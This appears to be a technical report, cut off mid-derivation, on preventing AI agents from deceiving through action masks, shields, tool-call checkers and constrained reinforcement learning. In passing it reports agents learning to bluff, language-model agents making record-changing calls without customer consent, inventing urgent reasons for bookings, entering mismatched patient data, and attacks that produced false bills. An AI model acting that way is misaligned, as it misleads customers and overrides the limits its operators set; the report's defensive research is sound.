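# Restricting dishonest actions in discrete action spaces and in open-ended language

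## Honest and dishonest actions, and what it takes to list them

An artificial agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and then observes the result. A chess engine is an agent, and so is a customer-service assistant that writes replies and issues refunds. An agent's action space is the set of actions available to it in a given situation. Its policy is the rule that sets the probability of choosing each of those actions. Developers seldom write a policy by hand. They usually train one with a learning algorithm, using a reward, which is a number that scores how good the outcome was. Training makes the actions that earned more reward more probable.

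If misleading somebody raises an agent's reward, training will tend to produce a policy that misleads. One remedy is to remove dishonest actions from the action space, so that the agent cannot choose them however much reward they would bring. This requires somebody to identify which actions are dishonest, which is sometimes easy for a program that picks from a fixed list of moves but usually hard for one that writes sentences. The number of possible sentences accounts for less of that difficulty than one might expect.

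### Lies and other ways to deceive

A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, made so that the listener will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). In one of its examples, Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today. Sophie believes she did get homework and wants Nicole to think she didn't, so she has lied even if Nicole doesn't believe her.

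A lie can be a true statement. The encyclopedia borrows an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner believes that a comrade is hiding with cousins and tells the interrogators that the comrade is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied by saying something true. A politician who sincerely but wrongly announces that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has said something false without lying. A fact-checker with perfect records would flag the politician and miss the prisoner's lie.

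Deception is a wider category than lying. It means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself, by words or by other actions. A householder who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief, deceives the thief without stating anything. An unmarried person who wears a wedding ring to put off admirers deceives them in the same way. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that the other person actually form the false belief. If the thief suspects a trap and stays at home, the householder has only tried to deceive.

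A misleading truth is a true statement chosen so that the listener draws a false conclusion. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, and she had a date with him the night before.

On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so nobody lies by keeping quiet unless the silence is an agreed signal. Whether silence can deceive is less settled. Suppose an employee reads that the chief executive resigned for health reasons, and a colleague who knows that the company forced the executive out for mismanaging funds says nothing. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan would call this deception by omission. Others object to calling it deception when someone merely stays ignorant. *Joseph Ellin's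 Definition of Lying* counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

Poker bluffs and sporting feints deceive without lying. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2019) argues that lying depends on messages having an accepted meaning, because only then can a message be false, while deception depends on how an audience will interpret what it observes. A large bet on a poor hand asserts nothing about the cards, but even rational opponents associate large bets with good hands. The bluffer relies on this association, because opponents who could see the hand would be inclined to call, and the bluffer would lose. A poker program that never bluffed would be more honest but probably easier to beat. A feint works in the same way on a defender's expectations. In *I shall feint*, Holt (2026) describes it as "a little fiction",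 for instance that the player is going left instead of right, and points out that feints break no rule and are often essential to playing well.

A lie can also deceive nobody, as when every referee inflates letters of recommendation and every employer discounts them.

All of these definitions depend on belief and intention, and it is an open question whether software has either. Researchers who need a working definition infer both from behaviour, as in the formal test for deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*.

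### The size of the action space

A chess player has a short list of legal moves to choose from, averaging about 25 according to *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023). In games played by the engine Stockfish, the number typically rises from 20 to 40 and then falls as pieces leave the board. The usual figure of fewer than 100 legal actions a turn holds for any normal game. Contrived positions can have more, but *Why a reachable position can have at most 218 playable moves* gives a computer-assisted proof that the maximum is 218.

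The board game Diplomacy has a far larger action space. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, negotiate before each turn, and then all reveal their orders at once. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, put the number of legal actions per turn at 10^21 to 10^64. Every unit on the board receives its own order, so the number of combinations multiplies with each unit. On the first turn, 22 units have about 10 legal orders each, which gives roughly 10^22 combinations. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports a median of 10^45.8 combinations in the movement phase across 21,831 games between humans, with a maximum of 10^64.3.

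Those counts cover the orders of all seven players together, so they overstate how many actions any one agent has to choose from. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), a single player controls up to 17 units, with an average of 26 valid orders each. A player with 17 units therefore has 26^17, or about 10^24, possible combinations of orders, compared with about a thousand for most players on the opening turn.

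There are more possible sentences in free text than possible actions in either game. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the vocabulary of OpenAI's gpt-oss models at 200,019 tokens, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives about the same figure for GPT-5. With a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, there are 200,019^n possible messages of n tokens. Five tokens allow more possibilities than the 10^24 available to a single Diplomacy player. Thirteen allow more than the largest turn on record for all seven players combined, and a paragraph of a hundred tokens allows about 10^530. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to write out.

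### What makes dishonest actions enumerable

Honesty does not necessarily get harder to enforce as these numbers grow, because a rule can recognise dishonest actions without listing them all, just as we can recognise an even number by its last digit. In this report, dishonest actions are *enumerable* if a rule can determine, from recorded facts, whether a given action in a given situation is dishonest. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* uses the word in a stronger sense when it describes a player's options as typically "too large to enumerate", meaning that a program cannot go through them one by one. Dishonest actions in the same game can still be enumerable in the weaker sense, since the rule only has to classify the action being considered.

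Suppose one Diplomacy player has promised another that the army in Ruhr will not move to Burgundy. A program can check whether the player kept the promise by reading only the order given to that army. Kramár and colleagues make such promises exact by writing them as contracts, which are agreements that limit each player's next action to a stated subset of the available actions. The check shows whether the player broke the promise, but not whether the promise was a lie when it was made, since a player can promise in good faith and change plans before the orders are due. Promise-breaking is a narrower category than dishonesty and much easier to establish.

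Chess shows the opposite combination. When a player leaves a knight where the opponent can capture it, the knight may be bait, or the player may have overlooked the threat. The board looks the same either way, so even with only about thirty possible moves to check, a referee couldn't tell from the board which ones break a rule against moves intended to mislead.

A short sentence can be just as hard to classify as honest or dishonest, because the answer depends on the speaker's state of mind, which no log records. Suppose a driver asks a local whether the bridge ahead will bear a truck, and the local says "it should be fine". The same words about the same bridge are honest if the local crossed it yesterday in something heavier, but a lie if the local saw a cracked beam this morning and wants the truck gone from the village. The local may also have no opinion about the bridge and just want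 to end the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case close to this last one, in which a man with no belief about a bridge persuades someone that it is safe when it is not. Some philosophers count this as deception, though the traditional definition does not.

The word "should" adds another problem, because it expresses a probability. Sobel considers a weather forecaster who has good grounds for a 95% chance of rain and announces 5%. Sobel would like to call this a lie but is not sure that one can, since an observer may be unable to document what the forecaster knew. A long run of forecasts would probably expose the habit, but a rule that blocks individual messages has to be applied to each forecast separately, and a single forecast is not enough evidence.

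Treating the model as choosing a single token at a time reduces the action space to about 200,000 options, which a computer can search almost instantly. But this doesn't help identify dishonest actions, because no token, such as "fine", is dishonest by itself.

### Pairing actions with facts

The problem with judging an item on its own also arises outside language. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) built a war game in which one player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and can only defend or retreat. An opponent sees the player's move but not its strength, and wants to attack only if the player is weak. The player gains 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

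The opponent's best policy is to attack whoever retreats. A weak player therefore earns 1 point by retreating. It earns 2 by defending, because the opponent mistakes it for a strong player and doesn't attack. So the weak player defends, which deceives the opponent, although the same move isn't deceptive when a strong player makes it.

The list for this game has to pair actions with states, so its entry is "defend, when weak". Deleting "defend" altogether would stop the bluff, but it would also take the natural, honest move away from the nine players in ten who are strong. Deleting "retreat" would force weak players to bluff. Sobel's definition of lying also depends on the state, since a message is a lie when the true state is outside what the message is accepted to mean. With two states and two messages, "the state is 0" and "the state is 1", there are four state-message pairs, and each message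 is a lie in one state and true in the other.

Whoever applies such a list must therefore have access to the facts. In the war game, the rule depends on the player's strength, which the opponent cannot see. An online poker site could in principle flag every large bet on a weak hand, because its server has a record of all the cards, but a rival at the table could not. This is one reason why the line between dishonesty that can be listed and dishonesty that cannot differs from the line between actions and statements. A server could catch the poker bluff even though it asserts nothing, while nobody with only a transcript could judge the remark about the bridge, which is a plain assertion.

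Some sentences can be checked against a record. If an assistant writes "I have issued your refund" and the payment log shows no refund, a rule can block the message. The rule will block honest mistakes as well as lies, and many operators would accept that. Sobel makes a similar concession about the law, saying that anyone enforcing a ban on lying would want to define truth by an objective standard instead of by the speaker's beliefs. An objective standard makes it possible to list more dishonest actions, but the rule then forbids false statements instead of lies. It also doesn't catch statements that are true but misleading. Mary's answer about Valentino would pass any check against the facts, and recognizing what is wrong with it requires knowing what John will infer.

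### Four views and three disputes

There are four competing views on what to do about this. The first is to remove dishonest actions before the agent can choose them, using an action mask or a shield. An action mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest. A shield is a monitor that checks each proposed action, or a whole policy, against a written rule and blocks or replaces what breaks it. The second view is to use constrained reinforcement learning, which leaves dishonest actions available but trains the agent to maximise reward while keeping the expected amount of dishonesty below a set limit. The third is to let a language model write freely and place an output classifier, a second trained model that judges the text, between it and the reader. The fourth is that no barrier around the model can prevent dishonesty in open-ended language, so honesty has to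 come from the model's own training.

People disagree about whether anyone can list the dishonest moves once agents negotiate and converse. Some also worry that an agent barred from dishonest actions will get the same results by talking. Removing options may make an agent worse at its task or take away honest moves along with the dishonest ones, and opinions differ on when the restriction is worth these losses.

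## The case for removing dishonest moves with masks and shields

Deleting dishonest moves is attractive because it requires no trust in the agent. Nobody has to find out what the program believes or whether its training made it honest. Penalties give a weaker assurance. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent penalized for unsafe actions during training may still choose an unsafe action, even after it has stopped exploring and is acting to the best of its knowledge.

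Deleting dishonest moves works only if a rule can identify them and every move that matters passes through the mask or shield that applies the rule. When both conditions hold, the agent can't make the deleted moves, even if it is badly trained or much cleverer than its developers. Most of the methods come from research on physical safety, where engineers want to be sure that a robot never drives into a wall. Applying them to dishonesty is a more recent idea.

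### Action masks

A policy gives each action a in a situation s a probability, written π(a | s). Let A(s) be the set of allowed actions in that situation. An action mask replaces the policy with a new one, π′:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z(s), if a is in A(s)

π′(a | s) = 0, if a is not in A(s)

Z(s) is the total probability of the allowed actions under the original policy. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

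Suppose the Diplomacy player has promised not to move the army in Ruhr to Burgundy, and the policy gives Burgundy a probability of 0.5, staying put 0.3 and Belgium 0.2. The mask deletes Burgundy, and dividing the other two probabilities by Z = 0.5 raises them to 0.6 and 0.4. Staying put is still 1.5 times as likely as Belgium, so the agent's preferences among the honest moves don't change. The mask would work just as well if the policy had given Burgundy a probability of 0.999.

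The formula fails if the mask forbids every action, because Z is then zero. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists for a situation without a safe action, and that the practical solution is to lower the requirement. A mask on dishonest moves must therefore leave at least one honest move in every situation, such as an order to hold or a refusal to answer.

Masks are easy to add to many agents, although it is hard to produce the list of forbidden actions that a mask needs. Several standard learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept this list as an extra input.

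### How to build a shield

A designer cannot always write the list by looking at one move at a time. Suppose a Diplomacy player promises one neighbour that an army will move to Burgundy, and promises another that the same army will stay where it is. Making the second promise doesn't break the first, but once the player has made both, every order breaks one of them. A rule against breaking promises therefore has to block the second promise, before either one is broken.

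A shield can do this because it plans ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to agents that learn. In the paper's running example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear.

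The designer first writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The rule against overflowing is G(level < 100). The rule about closing the valve is longer:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A promise to keep out of Burgundy next turn would have a similar form, G(promise → X ¬enter). The method handles safety rules, which require that something bad never happens, so any breach shows up after a finite number of steps. A promise to repay a favour "some day" would not qualify, since a player who hasn't repaid it can always do so later.

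Next, the designer supplies an abstract model of the environment. The model can be much coarser than reality, provided that it allows for everything the real environment might do. For the tank, the designer specifies that each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, while the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The model leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because that doesn't affect whether the tank overflows. The agent has to learn that relationship itself.

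A program then combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. For the tank, this game has 602 positions. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses any outcome that the model permits, and the agent loses if play reaches a position that breaks the rule. The program solves the game in advance by working backwards. It first marks the positions that break the rule, then keeps marking positions from which the environment can force play into a marked one, whatever the agent does, until there are none left to mark. The unmarked positions are safe, and the shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is a safe position.

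The solution for the tank contains numbers that are not in the rule. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. From 94 litres the tank could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, in which the tank could lose 3 litres. The shield therefore opens the valve when the level gets too low and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. Similarly, making both Diplomacy promises would lead to a marked position, so the shield would block the second promise.

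The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions, which is an action mask derived from the solved game. If it acts after, it allows safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. Replacement also works on an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

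When a shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the environment responds to an action the agent didn't propose, so the designer has to decide how to reward the proposal. The designer can punish the agent for it or give the agent whatever reward the replacement earned. An agent that receives the replacement's reward has no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always turns them into safe ones. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but may not eliminate them, so the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

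Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with a shield built like this never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Both results depend on the model. If the model omits something relevant to safety, the shield cannot guard against it, as Könighofer and colleagues stress in their 2025 review.

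The size of the game limits the method too. Marking the positions takes time proportional to the size of the game, and the game grows exponentially as the designer adds variables. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) avoids solving the whole game by analysing only the next few steps while the agent is running. The 2025 review reports that the best methods handle environments with billions of states. That is far fewer than the 10^24 combinations of orders open to a single Diplomacy player, but the model can leave out anything the rule doesn't cover. A shield for the Burgundy promise would need to track only one army and one promise.

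### How shielded agents perform

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order without hitting a wall. On one grid it also had to avoid standing on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, and on another it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shields took two seconds or less. The shielded robots never broke a rule and tended to learn faster. On the grid with bombs, an unshielded robot given large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward that the other versions achieved.

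The second task was to drive a simulated car around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield forced a submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers, but this made no difference to the scores. In the water tank task, all the agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

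Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all four cases. A shield can help an agent learn because the agent wastes no time on disasters. The details of the shield still mattered. On the grid with the moving opponent, the robot found the shortest route only when it could submit a ranking of three actions and was not punished for proposing unsafe ones.

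These results carry over only partly to dishonesty. A car gains nothing by crashing, so forbidding crashes doesn't hurt its performance once it has learned to drive. But bluffing often helps an agent, so one that can't bluff may do worse however well it learns.

Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main drawback is that it requires an approximate model, in advance, of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable, because otherwise there is no way to know which actions to allow. The model for a water tank is a few facts about flow rates, but a model for deception has to cover what the agent knows and what the other party will conclude, which is much harder to write down.

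Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, propose a shield that makes the designer's job easier. It has a list of unsafe actions for each situation and switches to a backup policy whenever the agent picks one of them. It doesn't need to predict what the action will lead to, which suits deception in one respect, because whether a bluff is deceptive depends on the facts at the time. However, the method assumes that unsafe actions earn the lowest possible reward and end the task in failure. This assumption lets the agent generalise from a short list to similar cases. A successful bluff earns a high reward, so the designer would have to override the game's scoring for the assumption to hold.

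A shield can also leave the agent itself less safe. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, with and without shields. The shields improved performance during training in every case, but in most experiments the policies learned with a shield behaved less safely than those learned without one. An agent that has never experienced the consequences of an unsafe action may rate it as highly as a safe one. Giving negative rewards for blocked actions did not solve the problem.

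An agent that trains behind a mask may likewise never learn to avoid dishonest moves, and could use them if the mask failed or somebody switched it off. This is a serious objection only if the mask is temporary, because the argument for removal doesn't depend on the agent becoming honest.

### A shield against deception

The shields described so far enforce rules about events, such as an overflow or a broken promise. Sahbane and colleagues built a shield that tests for deception itself, using the formal definitions in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Those definitions apply to games drawn as causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what.

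An agent believes a statement if it acts as if it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false. An agent intends to cause an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test for intent, the researchers suppose that the outcome would happen even under the other policy. If the agent would then be content with that policy, it chose its actual policy to cause the outcome.

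One agent, the signaller, deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

- The signaller intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
- The other agent believes the statement, and the statement is false.
- The signaller does not believe the statement.

The third condition requires only that the signaller lack the belief, not that it believe the opposite. So the man who has no opinion about the bridge but persuades a driver that it is safe would count as a deceiver if the other conditions held.

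The war game in which a weak player bluffs by defending shows how the test works. The signaller, who is strong with probability 0.9, either defends or retreats. They get 2 if they aren't attacked, and another 1 if they defend when strong or retreat when weak. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only those who retreat. The statement to test is "the signaller is strong". When the signaller is weak, the opponent spares it, as it would if it had observed strength, but it would have attacked had it observed weakness. By the definition, the opponent therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the signaller would prefer the honest policy, because it would gain a point by retreating when weak. So it defends in order to prevent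 the attack. Finally, the signaller does not believe it is strong, because it would still defend if it learned that it was weak, so all three conditions hold.

Deceiving the opponent raises the signaller's average payoff by 0.1 and lowers the opponent's by the same amount. If the signaller always defends, it earns 3 when strong and 2 when weak, an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The opponent never attacks and is right nine times in ten, so it averages 0.9. If the signaller is honest, it still earns 3 when strong, but when weak it retreats, the opponent attacks, and the signaller earns 1. Its average is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, while the opponent is always right and earns 1.0.

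A mask that forbids only "defend when weak" produces this honest outcome. If the mask forbids "defend" altogether, every signaller retreats. If the opponent keeps attacking signallers that retreat, a strong signaller earns nothing and a weak one earns 1. If the opponent learns that retreating no longer indicates weakness, it stops attacking, and the signaller's average recovers to 2.1.

| Forbidden action | Signaller's average | Opponent's average |
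|---|---|---|
| None (the signaller always defends) | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| "Defend when weak" | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| "Defend", if the opponent still attacks whoever retreats | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Defend", if the opponent adapts | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| "Retreat" | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Forbidding "defend" leaves the opponent no better informed than the bluff did, even when the opponent adapts. The signal becomes reliable only under the rule that depends on the signaller's strength.

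The shield of Sahbane and colleagues checks whole policies during training, rather than single moves. It starts from a reference policy that the designers know to be safe. When training produces a better policy, the shield tests it for deception in every setting, meaning every combination of facts that the game can start with. It rejects the policy if it finds deception in any setting, and otherwise makes it the new reference. The war game has only two settings, strong and weak, and a policy of always defending fails the test in the weak one. Because the shield checks every setting, it flags all the policies that are deceptive under the definitions, and no others.

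Sahbane and colleagues compared the shield with path-specific objectives, a method that removes the incentive to deceive by cutting an arrow in the causal diagram. During training, the signaller's choice then does not affect the opponent's decision. In the war game, the signaller therefore cannot change its chance of being attacked, so it can gain only the point for its preferred action. It learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Both methods found the best honest policy, whereas an agent with neither learned to bluff.

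The two methods gave different results in a second game. The signaller sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely, and sends a report to another player, who bets on the number. The signaller usually profits when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it profits more if the other player bets on the next number up (0 comes after 2). An honest signaller always reports the true number, while a deceptive one reports the next number whenever that is more profitable. The other player's best strategy is still to trust the deceptive signaller's report, because it is right nine times out of ten.

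Here the signaller can earn reward only by influencing the other player. With the arrow cut, nothing it does affects its reward, so every policy is equally good and it has nothing to learn. The other player gets no information and can only guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right. The shield rules out only the deceptive reports, and the agent trained with it learned to report the true number every time. Cutting the arrow prevents deception, but it also prevents honest kinds of influence such as teaching, persuading and coordinating.

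These are toy games, and Sahbane and colleagues say anyone could work out the best policies by hand. Each game lasts a single turn, and the other player's policy is fixed. Checking every setting is easy when there are only two, as in the first game, or six, as in the second, but thirty yes-or-no facts would produce more than a billion. The researchers suggest testing a random sample of settings in larger problems, which would give up the guarantee. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody knows how reliably it finds good policies from there.

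The most restrictive assumption may be that the opponent's policy is fixed. A temporal-logic rule refers to events that a log can record, but the deception test depends on what the players would have done if they had seen something else, so the shield needs the opponent's policy to apply it. For example, a weak signaller that defends deceives no one under these definitions if the opponent never attacks, because the opponent's behaviour doesn't depend on the signaller's strength. If the opponent changes, the list of deceptive moves may have to change too.

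Still, the test and the mask work well together in a small game. Designers could run the resource-intensive test once, learn that "defend when weak" is the deceptive move, and block it with a mask that only checks the signaller's strength.

### Language models and their tool calls

Nobody can list all dishonest sentences, so a mask is of little use on free text. But many language models also act through tool calls, which are structured commands to other software. A tool call has a name, such as "cancel reservation", and arguments, such as the reservation number. Some arguments make claims that can be false, such as that a patient's insurance is valid. A program can compare the name and arguments with a database before the call runs.

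*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) describes a shield for tool calls. Designers write the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and the researchers proved that the shield's decisions always match the policy's logical meaning. The policy can refer to past events. For instance, it can require the customer to confirm an exchange before the agent makes it. The shield takes its facts from the database and its own log of events, so an agent can't get a refund approved by asserting that the customer agreed to it. If the shield lacks the data it needs, it blocks the call.

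The researchers tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers bring requests to a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. The models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records without the shield, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, and none with it. The true number without the shield may be higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented.

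The zero follows from the design, since the shield executes only calls that its policy permits. The more informative result is how much the shield interfered with the work. Unshielded models completed 72.7% of tasks. When the shield refused calls without giving a reason, completion fell significantly, to 68.9%. When it named the broken rule and added a hint, the models completed 70.9%. This drop from the unshielded result is not statistically significant, since a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the shield had no effect. Even with this feedback, success in retail fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while it rose slightly in the other two domains.

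Few of the 33 forbidden calls were lies. Most broke rules about the order of steps or the state of a record, for example by acting on an account before identifying its owner. The 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped come somewhat closer to dishonesty, because 338 of them would have changed something without the customer's confirmation. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether shields can enforce rules on language models than on how much deception they prevent.

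LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it cannot block harmful replies. On a second benchmark, in which attackers try to make the models misbehave, attacks aimed only at the wording of the reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. The harmful replies included misstated bills and false claims about company policy.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that follows the classic method more closely. It is designed for agents that have to obey written manuals, such as a company's rules for booking travel. A group of language models translates the manual into temporal logic and constraints on the arguments of the agent's calls. A program then turns the temporal rules into a game between the agent and its environment and solves it in advance. The solution identifies which calls would make compliance impossible and which would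 bring the task closer to completion.

In the researchers' example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking, bans flights of less than 500 kilometres and restricts business class to urgent trips for which no economy seat is available. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR rejects the action, quotes the rule and suggests the check. It also keeps the agent from finishing until the booking is made, up to a limit on the number of calls. This version gives its verdicts as text, and Anand and colleagues call it the prompt shield.

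Their token shield works inside the model while it writes a call. It sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, raises the probability of tokens that belong to a useful call, and rescales the result. Apart from the increase for useful calls, this is the mask formula applied to tokens. A single token is rarely forbidden on its own, since "book_flight" and "book_train" start the same way. The shield therefore blocks a token in a tool's name only if every possible continuation leads to a forbidden tool. It also checks the finished call, because two arguments can be acceptable separately but not together.

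Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five of five attempts. On one set of office tasks, the prompt shield raised this from 62% to 77% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 64% to 72% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models made better use of the shield's written suggestions. The token shield usually worked better for the small model Llama 3.1, which sometimes ignored the suggestions and kept repeating blocked calls. The suggestions seem to matter a great deal. A rival system that uses a language model as its judge misread an airline's manual and blocked 50 calls in a row, so the agent could not finish.

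Some of the calls that MENTOR blocked contained false statements. When a booking system rejected business class for lack of an urgent reason, unshielded agents often invented one and tried again. With MENTOR, an agent did this in only one run, and the shield blocked the call because the user had never mentioned urgency. In another test, agents had to look up a patient's insurance and other details and enter them on a registration form. In 68% of the runs by the model Qwen3 that the benchmark scored as successes, the entries didn't match the lookup results. With the prompt shield, no successful run had this fault. The rule compares the form with the lookup results, so it catches mismatches whether they are careless or deliberate.

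Blocking the invented reason requires interpreting what the user said in ordinary language. MENTOR uses another language model, the labeler, to convert the request into fields such as "urgent: false" and to sort free-text replies from tools into fixed categories. The rest of the shield applies strict logic to the labeler's output. If a user writes "I really have to be there by Monday", the labeler has to decide whether that is an urgent reason, and no rule in the manual settles it. If the labeler wrongly records the trip as urgent, the shield will accept a false claim of urgency.

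The choice of labeler mattered a lot in one test domain. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, a shielded Qwen3 agent completed 80% of tasks on all three attempts. With any of five open models that had no special training, it completed between 2% and 7%. Without a shield, the same agent completed 33% of tasks on all five attempts, which is a harder standard, so a shield with a poor labeler was much worse than none. In a retail domain, the choice of labeler hardly mattered. A small open model that the researchers trained for the job came close to GPT-4.1 in most tests.

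LeanGuard also depends on interpreting language when it records a customer's consent. It is designed to use a separate confirmation screen, which would leave little to interpret. In the experiments, however, a language model replaced the screen and judged from the conversation whether the customer had agreed. The model made some mistakes, including an approval that left out the customer's limit on what to pay, and LeanGuard let the resulting calls through.

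## The case for penalising dishonesty with constrained reinforcement learning

A mask sorts every action into allowed or forbidden, so if its rule wrongly marks an honest action as dishonest, the agent loses that action completely. Supporters of penalties would rather keep every action available and reduce the agent's reward during training when it deceives. The agent then learns to avoid deceptions that gain it less reward than the penalty removes. The penalty can also reflect uncertainty about whether an action is deceptive. If the chance is 30%, the penalty can be 30% of the full amount, whereas a mask must either forbid the action or allow it.

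Penalties also suit organisations that state their requirements as rates. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) describes an operator who wants a model to assist with at most a few percent of harmful requests and to refuse at most a few percent of legitimate ones. Another operator might accept a sales assistant that occasionally misleads a customer if the only assistant that never does so hardly answers questions.

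A developer can either fix the penalty for each deception, or set a limit on the average amount of deception and let the training algorithm adjust the penalty to meet it. These two methods can produce very different agents.

### Limits and multipliers

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities of moving between states after each action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit on it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) traces the idea to Altman's 1999 work, which Achiam and colleagues extended to deep reinforcement learning in 2017.

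Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and c(s, a) the cost. For honesty, the cost could be 1 if the action deceives someone and 0 otherwise. A policy π then has an expected total reward J(π) and an expected total cost C(π):

J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]

C(π) = E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)]

Here t is the step number, and E is the average over everything that could happen under the policy. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The problem is to find the policy with the highest J(π) among those with C(π) ≤ d, where d is the limit.

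The standard method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, combines reward and cost in one expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative and acts as the price of a unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, then adjusts the price:

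λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight on deception changes. The weight rises when the agent deceives more than the limit allows and falls, though never below zero, when it deceives less. At the solution, the weight equals the extra reward the agent could earn per unit increase in the limit, which *CLAUSE* (2025) calls the shadow price. A developer can therefore infer from a high shadow price that the agent is giving up a lot of reward to be honest.

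A limit on average cost gives a weaker guarantee than a shield, which prevents every violation in every run as long as its model is accurate. An agent that stays within a limit of one deception per hundred conversations could still deceive the same customer three times in one morning. In theory, a limit of zero would close this gap, because costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means no deceptions. In practice, training estimates the average from samples and only gets close to the limit.

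Developers can combine multipliers with a mask. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) describes a mobile network in which each base station has an energy budget. The agent learns through multipliers to respect the budgets on average, and a mask then switches off any station that has used up its budget, so that every run stays within budget. The mask is off during training so that the agent can learn from its violations. Training without the mask would also help with the worry that an agent trained behind a mask never learns to avoid the moves the mask deletes.

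### A deception budget in the war game

The war game shows the difference between a limit and a price. The opponent's policy stays fixed, so a strong signaller still earns 3, and a weak one earns 2 if it bluffs and 1 if it retreats. If a weak signaller bluffs with probability q, the average payoff is:

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (2q + (1 − q)) = 2.8 + 0.1q

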